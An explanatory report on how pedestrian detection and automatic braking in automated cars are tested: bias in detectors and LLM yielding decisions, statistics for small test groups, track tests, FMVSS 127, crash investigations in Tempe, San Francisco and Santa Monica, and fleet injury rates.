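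Neither this study nor the one by Li and colleagues measured how often detectors miss wheelchair users. Detectors may well miss them more often than other pedestrians, because a seated person is shorter and the wheels and frame cover part of the legs, but only a test with enough wheelchair users could confirm this.

In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the decision that follows detection by asking language models whether a car should stop for a pedestrian. They had a model describe 3,157 images of people about to cross, mostly from driving data sets such as JAAD and PIE, and removed any mention of gender. They then added one personal characteristic at a time to each description, such as "wheelchair user", one of 13 labels for disability. The rest of the text stayed the same, so any change in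 the answer had to come from the added words.

Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop in 92 per cent of scenes when the text did not mention gender, 61 per cent when it described the pedestrian as female, and 10 per cent when it described them as paralysed. Llama-3.1 chose to stop in 95 per cent of scenes for "paralysed" and at least 99.6 per cent for every other disability label. The lower rates for "paralysed" may partly come from a contradiction in the text, which also describes the person as trying to cross. This does not explain Qwen-3's lower rate for pedestrians described as female.

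The team also tested models that receive the image itself. They selected scenes in which a model had answered that the person intended to cross and that the car needed to stop. When asked separately whether the car should stop, the models answered yes in a median of only 1 to 30 per cent of these scenes across the groups of pedestrians. Such a model is unfit to control a car, whichever group the pedestrian belongs to. The models were small or are now several generations old, and the test used single images, so the results cannot be applied to a current driving system without repeating the test on that system.

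### What small groups can show

Each group in a challenging test set is usually small. Two of the models that Azarmi and colleagues tested each caught 5 of the 17 people who crossed in front of an accelerating car. That is a recall of 29 per cent, but a model with a true recall anywhere from 10 to 56 per cent (the 95 per cent confidence interval) could plausibly produce the same result. A model with a true recall of 10 per cent would catch five or more of 17 people only 2.5 per cent of the time, and one with a true recall of 56 per cent would catch five or fewer just as rarely.

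The next table applies the same calculation to groups in the study by Li and colleagues, using group sizes derived from the published percentages.

| Group and detector | Missed | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in rain, Faster R-CNN | 6 of 20 | 30% | 12–54% |
| Dark-skinned people in rain, YOLOX | 5 of 37 | 14% | 5–29% |
| Children at night, Cascade R-CNN (first version) | 29 of 71 | 41% | 29–53% |

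Small groups can also make a real difference seem to disappear. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias, because three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer had a statistically significant gap between children and adults in rain. For one of those three, PRNet, the gap grew from 20.4 to 21.7 percentage points but was no longer significant because only 20 children were left in the test.

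A clean result has limits too. If a detector has a true miss rate p, the chance that it finds all of n independently chosen people is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which this chance is 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 300 people without a miss, this gives the limit of 1 per cent mentioned earlier. One miss among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent. Supporting a claim of less than one miss in 10,000 would require testing 30,000 people without a miss.

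The formula requires independent trials, which frames from one video are not, because misses tend to persist from one frame to the next. The effective number of trials is roughly

n_effective = n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

where m is the number of frames per person and r is the correlation between results for the same person, from 0 for independent frames to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a test has 300 frames, 30 each from ten people, and r is 0.8. The 300 frames are then worth about 12 independent trials. Even if the detector found the person in every frame, its true miss rate could be as high as 22 per cent, although a tester who counted frames would claim less than 1 per cent.

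Different people in the same clip are not fully independent either, because they share the light, the rain and the camera. The safest method is to treat each clip, or each drive, as one unit. Testers can draw whole drives at random from the test set many times and calculate the miss rate each time to see how much the result depends on a few drives.

### Generated images

Because rare cases are so hard to collect in sufficient numbers, many teams generate them. Fog is one of the simpler effects to add to a real photograph. The usual formula mixes the original colour J of each point with the colour A of the fog:

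I = Jt + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−3d/V)

Here d is the point's distance from the camera and V is the visibility. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, t is 0.41 for a person 30 metres away, so the contrast between that person and the background directly behind them falls to 41 per cent of its original value.

The formula leaves out drops on the windscreen, light from the car's headlamps scattered back by the fog, and any change in how people walk or dress. Li and colleagues chose real images partly because simple filters ignore such changes. Developers can control all of these by rendering the whole scene in a simulator, but each then depends on the programmer's assumptions.

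Testers can use errors on generated images to decide which real cases to look for. Correct results are weaker evidence that the system will work on the road, because the images may lack the features that cause errors there. To check how well generated images stand in for real ones, testers can generate images of conditions that also appear in real recordings, such as rain at dusk, and compare the miss rates. If the rates are similar, results on generated images of rarer conditions are more credible.

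### Finding gaps in coverage

Researchers can also compare real recordings with a catalogue of generated cases. In *PCICF*, Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2026) built such a catalogue, called MoreSMIRK, from an earlier set of simulated scenes with one pedestrian each. Its scenes have up to three people walking from each side of the road, in four arrangements: one person, two close together, two with a gap, or three in a row. There are 8 patterns with people coming from one side only (4 arrangements × 2 sides) and 96 with people coming from both sides (4 × 4 arrangements × 6 starting times for the group from the left), for a total of 104.

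The PCICF program then looks for the pattern that best matches a real video. It detects and tracks the pedestrians and keeps only those who cross from one side to the other. In each frame, it measures how much they overlap with six adjacent areas in front of the car. It converts the six values into one number, using a curve that passes through every point of a six-dimensional grid and keeps most neighbouring points close together. Over time, the numbers form a pattern like a bar code, which the program compares with the patterns from the 104 simulated crossings.

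Gu and colleagues labelled 158 crossing sequences from PIE by hand and ran the program on them. There is a large gap between their labels and the catalogue.

| Type of crossing | Patterns in MoreSMIRK | Sequences from PIE |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 2 | 111 |
| Several people, same direction | 6 | 39 |
| People from both sides | 96 | 8 |

Eight sequences can match at most eight of the 96 two-way patterns, so at least 88 of those patterns are missing. Someone testing a system for busy crossings could tell from this table what to film or simulate next.

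The program is less reliable than the labels. It correctly matched 85 per cent of people crossing alone from the left and 80 per cent of those crossing alone from the right. Most of its errors involved people far from the car, and it once counted a person printed on the side of a tram. Two-way crossings were much harder. One sequence with four people crossing from the left and one from the right best matched the pattern for one person from each side, at 80 per cent. A tester who used the program to count rare crossings would therefore have to check its results by eye.

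The catalogue also has no wheelchair users or e-scooter riders, though Gu and colleagues plan to add people with disabilities. All its pedestrians walk at a fixed speed, and the program discards any who turn back before the middle of the road. A data set could therefore match all 104 patterns and still lack many kinds of crossing.

### Conditions nobody listed

A list of test situations will always miss some dangerous ones, however long it is. Gu and colleagues report an example from ISO 21448, a standard that covers hazards that arise without any part breaking down. In the example, the detection software ignores a person on a skateboard because they move faster than the pedestrians in the training data. Testers would miss this hazard if they had not thought to include skateboarders.

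Testers can at least measure how well a system handles things it was not trained on. Huang and colleagues describe LostAndFound, a data set of small obstacles on the road whose test set includes nine objects that are new to the model. A team could do the same for pedestrians by removing everyone with a pushchair from the training data and testing the detector on people with pushchairs, then repeating this for umbrellas, crutches and skateboards. If the miss rate rises sharply each time, it will probably also rise for cases the team did not test.

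Testers can also estimate how often unlisted cases will occur. If they sort n encounters into kinds, and N₁ of these kinds occurred exactly once, the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is about N₁/n. With 10,000 encounters and 40 kinds that occurred once, the chance is about 0.4 per cent, or one encounter in 250. The estimate depends on how finely the testers divide the kinds, and it holds only for roads and seasons like those in the sample. It does not measure how dangerous the new kinds will be.

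A car could also check for unfamiliar situations while driving and slow down when it finds one. Gu and colleagues suggest using PCICF for this, since a crossing that matches none of the stored patterns may be outside what the developers tested. However, PCICF can compare only people its detector has found, so if the detector misses the skateboarder, the car gets no warning.

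## Track tests with dummies and simulated encounters

Track tests cover the whole car, from camera image to braking. Testers measure whether the car hits a dummy and at what speed, so they do not need to know where the detector drew its box or what the action model predicted. A car can stop in time despite a poorly placed box, or hit the dummy after a perfect detection because it braked too late.

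Small delays in braking have large effects on the result. A car at 40 km/h needs 8.8 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If it starts braking 0.3 seconds late, it is only 5.5 metres from the dummy and hits it at about 25 km/h. A car that starts braking 8.8 metres away but slows at only 4.3 m/s² hits the dummy at about the same speed. Engineers can tell these two faults apart from a record of the car's deceleration, but they need other data to determine whether the detector was late or the planner waited too long.

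### Ratings and a legal minimum

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), funded by US car insurers, and Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, test new cars to inform buyers. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) sets a legal minimum for new cars in the United States. The table describes the main pedestrian tests, using Euro NCAP's versions from the early 2020s.

| | IIHS | Euro NCAP | FMVSS 127 |
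|---|---|---|---|
| Adult dummy | Crosses, or walks along the lane | Also stands in for people behind or beside a reversing or turning car | Crosses from either side, stands in the lane, or walks along it |
| Child dummy | Comes out from behind parked vehicles | Comes out from behind parked vehicles | Comes out from behind parked vehicles |
| Car's speed | 20 to 60 km/h | Mostly up to 60 km/h | 10 to about 65 km/h |
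| Light | Day and dark | Day and dark | Day and dark |
| Result | Points for slowing or stopping | Points for slowing or stopping | No contact allowed |

The dummies are soft figures that a motorised platform pulls across the track. In the two US programmes, the child appears only in daylight.

The child test is less severe than the worst case described earlier, in which a car at 50 km/h had only 10 metres left when a walking child came into view. There, the child reached the edge of the car's path just as the car arrived. In the Euro NCAP and FMVSS 127 tests, the child would meet the middle of the bumper if the car did not brake, so the child walks almost a metre farther before the car arrives. With the same parked car and walking speed, the moving car has about 18 metres instead of 10. A car can therefore pass the test and still hit a child who steps out slightly later.

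The pass marks also differ. A car that slows from 50 to 10 km/h before impact earns points in a rating, because slowing that much would probably save a life, but it fails a no-contact test. FMVSS 127 separately requires some braking over a wider range of speeds. According to BodyShop Business' *NHTSA Issues Finalized Rule on Automatic Emergency Braking*, the system must brake for an imminent collision at any speed above 6.2 mph (10 km/h). The upper limit for pedestrians is 45 mph (72 km/h), as National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* explains. No test requires the car to stop in time near that limit.

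### When FMVSS 127 takes effect

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted the standard in May 2024, with a compliance date of 1 September 2029 for most manufacturers. That November it corrected an error in the obstructed pedestrian scenario (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, Federal Register, 2024).

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the date from 2029 to 1 September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. The proposed rule is open for comment for 60 days after publication, and the 2029 date remains in force unless NHTSA makes the rule final. The headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reads as if the change were already final, and Land Line's *NHTSA* presents the new dates as settled.

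NHTSA doubts that all new cars can comply with the rule by 2029, and those that don't could not be sold. The main carmakers' association sued in January 2025, and the court has put the case on hold. The association calls the rule practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. Its best-known objection is about stopping behind another vehicle from 62 mph (100 km/h), which has little to do with pedestrians.

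### Results by day and by night

NHTSA reports that, in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no pass rates, so readers can't tell whether most cars failed narrowly or a few failed badly.

NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, from September 2026, reports that 102 models met new criteria for pedestrian protection. The tests fire model heads and legs at the front of a car to measure injuries from a collision, and they do not involve automatic braking. NHTSA evaluates pedestrian braking separately in its ratings for 2027 models, a year later than planned (Shepardson, 2025).

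Crash statistics suggest that darkness is the main weakness of automatic braking for pedestrians. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) cites earlier research that found such braking lowers the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night.

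### The experiment with reflective clothing

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested whether brighter clothes or better street lighting would help cars brake automatically for pedestrians at night. They drove three 2023 models (a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester) at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy that crossed the track at a right angle.

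The dummy wore one of four outfits: a black sweatshirt and trousers, the same clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a reflective jacket over black trousers, or a white sweatshirt and trousers. The strips followed a pattern similar to that on road workers' clothing. The researchers left the crosswalk without extra light or used light towers to provide 10 lux or the 20 lux that US federal guidance recommends. All these runs used low beams. The researchers tried high beams only with the black outfit and no extra light.

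The table gives the average reduction in speed, where 100 per cent means that the car stopped before reaching the dummy.

| Car and lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, no extra light | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, no extra light | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
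| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Forester, no extra light | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forester, 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With high beams on and the dummy in black clothing, the CR-V slowed by 40 per cent, the CX-5 slowed by 68 per cent, and the Forester stopped every time.

Over all runs, the CR-V hit the dummy 84 per cent of the time, the CX-5 88 per cent and the Forester 2 per cent. These rates depend on which outfits and lighting the researchers chose, so they are not failure rates for night driving. The Forester's 2 per cent was a single collision, which implies about 50 runs per car, or roughly four for each combination. (The 82 per cent in the table seems to be the figure for that one run, since the car stopped in all the others.)

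With so few runs, some of the differences may be due to chance. The CR-V slowed by 95 per cent for white clothing at 10 lux but by only 62 per cent at 20 lux, the opposite of what we would expect if more light helps. If there were four runs, one without any braking would lower the average from 95 to 71 per cent.

Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 slowed at all for the strips at any light level in about a dozen runs each, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

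### Which cues the braking systems used

Two of the outfits differed only in the strips. At 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed by 84 per cent for the dummy in black, but not at all when the same black clothes had strips. The dummy's size, path and speed were unchanged, so the strips must have affected the system's response. This is the same method as editing an image without changing the right answer, but applied to a finished car whose software the researchers could not inspect.

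Human drivers recognise a person quickly from strips on the joints because the strips move in the pattern of a walking body. The two systems evidently did not benefit from that pattern. They may rely instead on a person's outline, which bright strips break up. The strips may also overexpose parts of the camera image, or the software may discard bright reflections because they usually come from road signs and posts. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware is inadequate or that the detection algorithms handle changes in appearance poorly. IIHS considers the cause unclear.

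Subaru's Forester stopped for almost every outfit, possibly because its system uses two cameras, which can measure the distance to an object without first recognising it as a person. But the three cars also differ in their headlights, training data and braking rules, so the cause is uncertain.

Outsiders see only that the car did not slow down, but Honda and Mazda could narrow down the cause by running the recorded camera images through their own detectors. If the detector draws no box around the dummy, the problem lies in the camera or the detector. If it draws a steady box and the car still does not brake, the problem lies in a later step, such as a filter against false alarms.

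### Simulation in which the car's actions count

Testers can vary clothing, light and timing far more cheaply in a simulator than on a track. In a closed-loop simulation, the simulator produces a camera image, the driving software processes it and calculates how hard to brake, and the simulator moves the car accordingly before producing the next image. This repeats many times a second until the car passes the pedestrian, stops or hits someone.

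Recorded video cannot respond in this way. Suppose a clip comes from a car that kept driving at 50 km/h towards a person 20 metres away. After one second, the person in the clip is 6.1 metres away. If the software under test had braked at 7 m/s² during that second, the distance would be 9.6 metres. With the camera from the earlier example, a person 1.7 metres tall would be 177 pixels tall at that distance, but they are 279 pixels tall in the recording. Once the software brakes, the remaining frames no longer match what the car's camera would record.

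The difference matters most for predicting crossings, because a simulated pedestrian can wait if the car keeps its speed and cross if it slows. But a programmer has to write that rule, and a system may learn to work well only for pedestrians who follow it.

Some simulators skip the camera images and give the planner a list of objects with their exact positions. This runs faster and is useful for testing how the planner chooses its speed, but it assumes a perfect detector.

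### Checking a simulator against the track

To check a simulator, testers run the same encounter in it and on a track, with the same speeds, starting positions and light. They should compare when braking starts and how fast the car is going at any impact, as well as whether there is a collision. If they compare only whether there is a collision, they can miss errors that cancel out, such as when the simulated car detects the dummy too late but brakes too hard.

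In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues used a simulator to find safe and dangerous encounters between a self-driving car and a crossing pedestrian, then staged a selection on a track with a real car and a dummy. More than 90 per cent of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track, but only about 60 per cent of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track.

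The simulator was therefore useful for choosing which encounters to stage, although it raised many false alarms. It was less useful as a substitute for track tests, because a small share of the encounters it rated as safe were unsafe. The comparison covered only one car and few runs, so the percentages may not hold for other simulators.

A simulator that matches track results in one condition may not match them in another. It could reproduce the CX-5's braking for a dummy in black but get it wrong for one wearing reflective strips, because it would have to model how the strips reflect headlights and how the camera responds. The clothing results would be a demanding test of any simulator that manufacturers use for night driving. Generated images have the same problem when testers use them to evaluate a detector on its own.

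### What a pass leaves open

The CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-highest grade, in IIHS's night test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. In the clothing experiment, with low beams and no extra light, the same model did not slow for any of the four outfits. The two results do not contradict each other, because the rating combines several scenarios and includes runs with high beams, but a buyer could easily expect the grade to cover more.

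Manufacturers know the dummies, speeds and scenarios in advance and can tune their systems to them. Tuning can improve performance, and IIHS says carmakers are working on night performance because its ratings now emphasise it. Tuning can also produce a system that recognises the standard dummy better than it recognises people. A dummy keeps a constant speed and never hesitates, turns back or looks at a phone, so these tests barely measure how well a system predicts whether a pedestrian will cross.

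Track tests also have few runs. If a car avoids the dummy in all four runs, its true failure rate in that situation could still be as high as 53 per cent, by the earlier calculation for small groups. When every run contains a dummy, the test cannot measure false alarms. NHTSA has asked for data on unnecessary braking.

Results for assisted braking do not carry over to driverless cars. Emergency braking usually waits until a collision is imminent, because the driver is supposed to act first and would soon switch off a system that braked too often. A driverless car has to choose a safe speed long before that point, and it often has more sensors. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, finds the proposed delay to FMVSS 127 confounding while the government is fast-tracking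 driverless cars that also brake automatically. This is a fair criticism of policy, but the CR-V's failures are not evidence of how a driverless car would respond to the same dummy.

Anyone with a car, a dummy and a closed road can repeat a track test without the maker's permission, data or source code, which isn't true of most of the evidence from manufacturers. IIHS found the problem with reflective strips this way in cars already on sale, and Honda or Mazda can repeat the same runs to check whether a software change worked.

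Testers could make it harder for manufacturers to tune their systems to the test by publishing a range of outfits, speeds and walking paths and choosing the actual runs from it at random. They would have to use the same runs for every car, because otherwise one car might score lower only because its runs were harder.

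## Crashes and driving records of deployed vehicles

On public roads, cars encounter pedestrians in situations that testers did not plan. After a crash, investigators can often use the car's log to reconstruct what the software detected, what it predicted and when it braked. Investigators have documented a few American collisions in this detail. To assess whole fleets, statisticians compare their injury rates with those of human drivers, which requires data from a very large number of miles.

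### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes, obtained the car's data, and the table summarises the log in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

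| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays in place |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
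| 1.5 | Other | Stays in place, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The first detection came early enough for the car to stop. The car was 107 metres away and travelling at about 71 km/h, so with a half-second delay and braking at 7 m/s² it would have needed 38 metres.

The prediction failed because the software discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it changed her classification. It could not calculate a speed from a single position, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted longer, the software also assigned her a goal typical of that class. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane normally travel along it, so the software predicted that she would pass beside the car.

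Uber's software never classified the woman its test car struck as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not designed to assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted from her movement that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The models that Azarmi and colleagues tested learned a similar weakness from recordings, whereas Uber's engineers had left such crossings out of the design.

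The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres from the woman. Uber had programmed the software not to brake for the first second of an emergency, a delay called action suppression, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

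Braking at once would still have made a large difference. If the car had reached 7 m/s² within 0.35 seconds, which Uber's later settings allow, it would have hit her at about 37 km/h. By the formula in EPSM, the danger-weighted score described earlier, the chance of death for a 49-year-old is about 32 per cent at 63 km/h and 2 per cent at 37 km/h.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. She had been looking down towards her phone, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The agency also blamed Uber's weak safety procedures. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the software was driving, partly because the two radar systems could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20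 variations and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the woman 88 metres away and braked in time. Uber had made the changes with this crash in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other encounters.

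### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the crash for Cruise, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The planner was designed to clear the lane after a side impact, so it moved the car. A side camera showed the woman's legs, but the software did not track her. Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behave after a collision.

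Crossing prediction could not have prevented the dragging, because the woman was already under the car. Detection benchmarks don't cover this situation either, because their images show people in front of a car, usually upright, and the scoring ends before any impact. Track tests normally end at contact, so testers would need a separate test with a dummy trapped under or beside the car.

### Santa Monica, 2026

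On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the notice that opened the regulator's investigation five days later.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a slightly different account, based on video from the school and the car. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The child got out of the last one, went round the front of it and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. If this is right, the Waymo car was passing a line of stopped cars at school drop-off time, when a careful driver would expect children to get out.

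Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. She had minor injuries. The car's speed before braking mattered a great deal, as in the earlier sight-line calculation.

A small difference in that speed might have prevented the contact. If a car slows from 17 to 6 mph over a certain distance, the same braking over the same distance would stop any car travelling at up to

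√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

A car at 15 mph would therefore have stopped in time, even ignoring that it would have covered less ground during the delay and so had more room to brake.

The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 12 metres before it. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. The published figures don't show whether it had. If the car began to react 5.5 metres before the impact, it had travelled about 6.5 metres since leaving the zone. A car leaving the zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph over that distance with a gentle acceleration of about 1 m/s².

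### The modelled human driver

Waymo also claims that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph (23 km/h). Waymo does not explain the model in its statement. It has previously published a reference driver model called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"). NIEON uses data on real drivers to estimate when a human would start to respond as a danger becomes apparent, and then simulates the braking. TechYes' *Waymo av safety study response time crash avoidance* describes how Waymo used such a benchmark to rerun earlier crashes with a simulated human driver.

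If both brake at 7 m/s², the claim implies that the human would have started to brake 0.3 seconds later than the car, which is plausible. At that rate, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph travels 3.6 metres while braking, and one that slows from 17 to 14 mph travels 1.3 metres. A car moving at 17 mph covers the difference of 2.3 metres in 0.3 seconds.

But this comparison assumes the human driver starts at the same speed. With a total delay of one second, a driver approaching at 15 mph would have hit the child at about 8 mph, and one approaching at 12 mph would have stopped in time. The model supports Waymo's claim about reaction time but does not show whether an attentive human would have driven past the queue at 17 mph.

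NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough so close to a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, and whether they keep to the speed limits there. It is also examining what the car did after the impact, which is when the Cruise car failed.

The NTSB is still looking for the probable cause and intends to recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. According to its preliminary account of 3 March 2026, the Waymo car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

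### Separating the camera from the rest of the car

These crashes provide little evidence about the vision model alone. According to the log from the Tempe crash, the first classification came from radar and all later ones came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The woman became visible in the camera recordings only about two seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 38 metres away. A police officer who repeated the drive at low speed could see a person with a bicycle from 194 metres. The recordings may be darker than the actual scene, so they don't show what a camera-only system would have detected.

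Waymo credits "our technology" with detecting the pedestrian in the Santa Monica crash and does not name a sensor. The company could run the recorded camera images through its vision model alone and publish when the model first produced a stable box around the pedestrian. It could do the same with the laser and radar data to show how much the camera contributed.

Crash records also leave out many camera errors. If the camera model misses a person but the laser sensor detects them, the car brakes and there is no crash to report. A carmaker that wanted to remove the laser sensor therefore could not use the fleet's good record as evidence that the camera is enough on its own. It would have to search ordinary driving logs for people whom only the other sensors detected.

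### Injury rates across a fleet

Waymo says its cars have had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers in the cities where it operates, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA estimated that Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding 2 million miles a week.

Comparing driverless cars' crashes with those of human drivers requires a benchmark, which is the number of crashes that humans would have had over the same distance. TechYes' *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (2023) explains two adjustments in an early version of Waymo's method. The benchmark excluded highway driving because Waymo's cars did not use highways at the time. Waymo also raised the human crash figures because human drivers often don't report minor crashes, while Waymo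 has to report every contact with another vehicle.

Both adjustments are reasonable, and both tend to help Waymo in a comparison of pedestrian injuries. Leaving out highways raises the rate for human drivers because city streets have more pedestrians per mile, and the second adjustment raises it directly. The Waymo safety page counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame but includes crashes that no driver in the Waymo car's position could have prevented.

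A percentage reduction also needs a margin of error. Suppose the benchmark is 50 pedestrian-injury crashes and the fleet has four. The reduction is 92 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 80 to 98 per cent if the benchmark is exact. If the true benchmark were only 25, the reduction would still be 84 per cent, so even a large error in the benchmark would not eliminate an advantage of this size.

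The main studies come from Waymo's staff, and outsiders cannot fully check them. IIHS takes its mileage figures from the company's reports, which give 39 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles for 2024. IIHS notes that other operators publish little or no mileage and that no national rule requires them to. NPR reports that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Any such analysis depends on Waymo's mileage figures.

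Crash counts are misleading without the number of miles driven. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). IIHS gives 5 million driverless miles for Los Angeles in 2024, which makes that year's rate about 14 crashes per million miles. If the cars drove 16 million miles in 2025, the rate would be about the same, although the count tripled. Of the 186 crashes reported so far in 2026, 82 happened while the Waymo car was standing still.

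Experts told the Los Angeles Times that the data reflect limited operating conditions. A low crash rate in cities that Waymo chose, on roads it has mapped, is good evidence about the safety of its cars on those roads, but weak evidence about their safety in snow or the safety of another company's cars.

### How many miles a rare event requires

Pedestrian deaths are much rarer than injuries. Each year about 7,000 pedestrians die on US roads and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles, so there is roughly one death for every 450 million miles. A fleet as dangerous to pedestrians as the average American driver would cause 0.22 deaths on average in 100 million miles, and the chance that it would cause none is e^(−0.22), or about 80 per cent.

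The limit of 3/n from small test groups also works for miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet kills pedestrians no more often than human drivers do, it would have to drive

3 × 450 million = 1.35 billion miles

without a death. At 2 million miles a week, this takes 13 years. A single death raises the requirement to about 2.1 billion miles, because the factor of 3 becomes 4.7. If the count ignores fault, the death does not have to be the car's doing. In August 2026, a Waymo was one of the vehicles in a Dallas crash that killed a pedestrian, although it did not appear to be at fault, according to the Los Angeles Times.

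Showing an improvement takes far more driving. If a fleet killed 20 per cent fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, it would have to drive about 65 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating any improvement at 95 per cent confidence. Human drivers would kill about 144 pedestrians over that distance. The national average also includes rural roads and highways, so a benchmark for city streets would change these distances but not their scale.

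Uber's record before the Tempe crash shows how little the absence of earlier pedestrian collisions can prove. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company's list of 37 earlier crashes and incidents includes none in which a car hit a pedestrian. Even if those trips were independent and none involved such a collision, the true rate could have been as high as about one in 17,000 trips.

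These calculations assume the system stays the same, but companies update their software every few weeks or months. If only miles driven with the current version count, a fleet never accumulates enough. Statisticians have developed methods for carrying evidence over from one version to the next, but these require reasons to believe the new version is no worse.

### Missing detail in operational data

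Driving logs can also contain evidence from the millions of decisions that do not end in a crash. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied what happens when such logs lack detail. Their example is a safety monitor that checks the planned path and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous path (a miss).

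In the example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, with two false alarms and two misses. A coarse log would record four failures without separating false alarms from misses. If an intervention was necessary in 100 of the 50,000 cases, the detailed log gives a miss rate of 2 per cent. With the coarse log, the miss rate could be anywhere from 0 to 4 per cent, depending on how many of the four failures were misses. The overall failure rate is 0.008 per cent regardless of that number.

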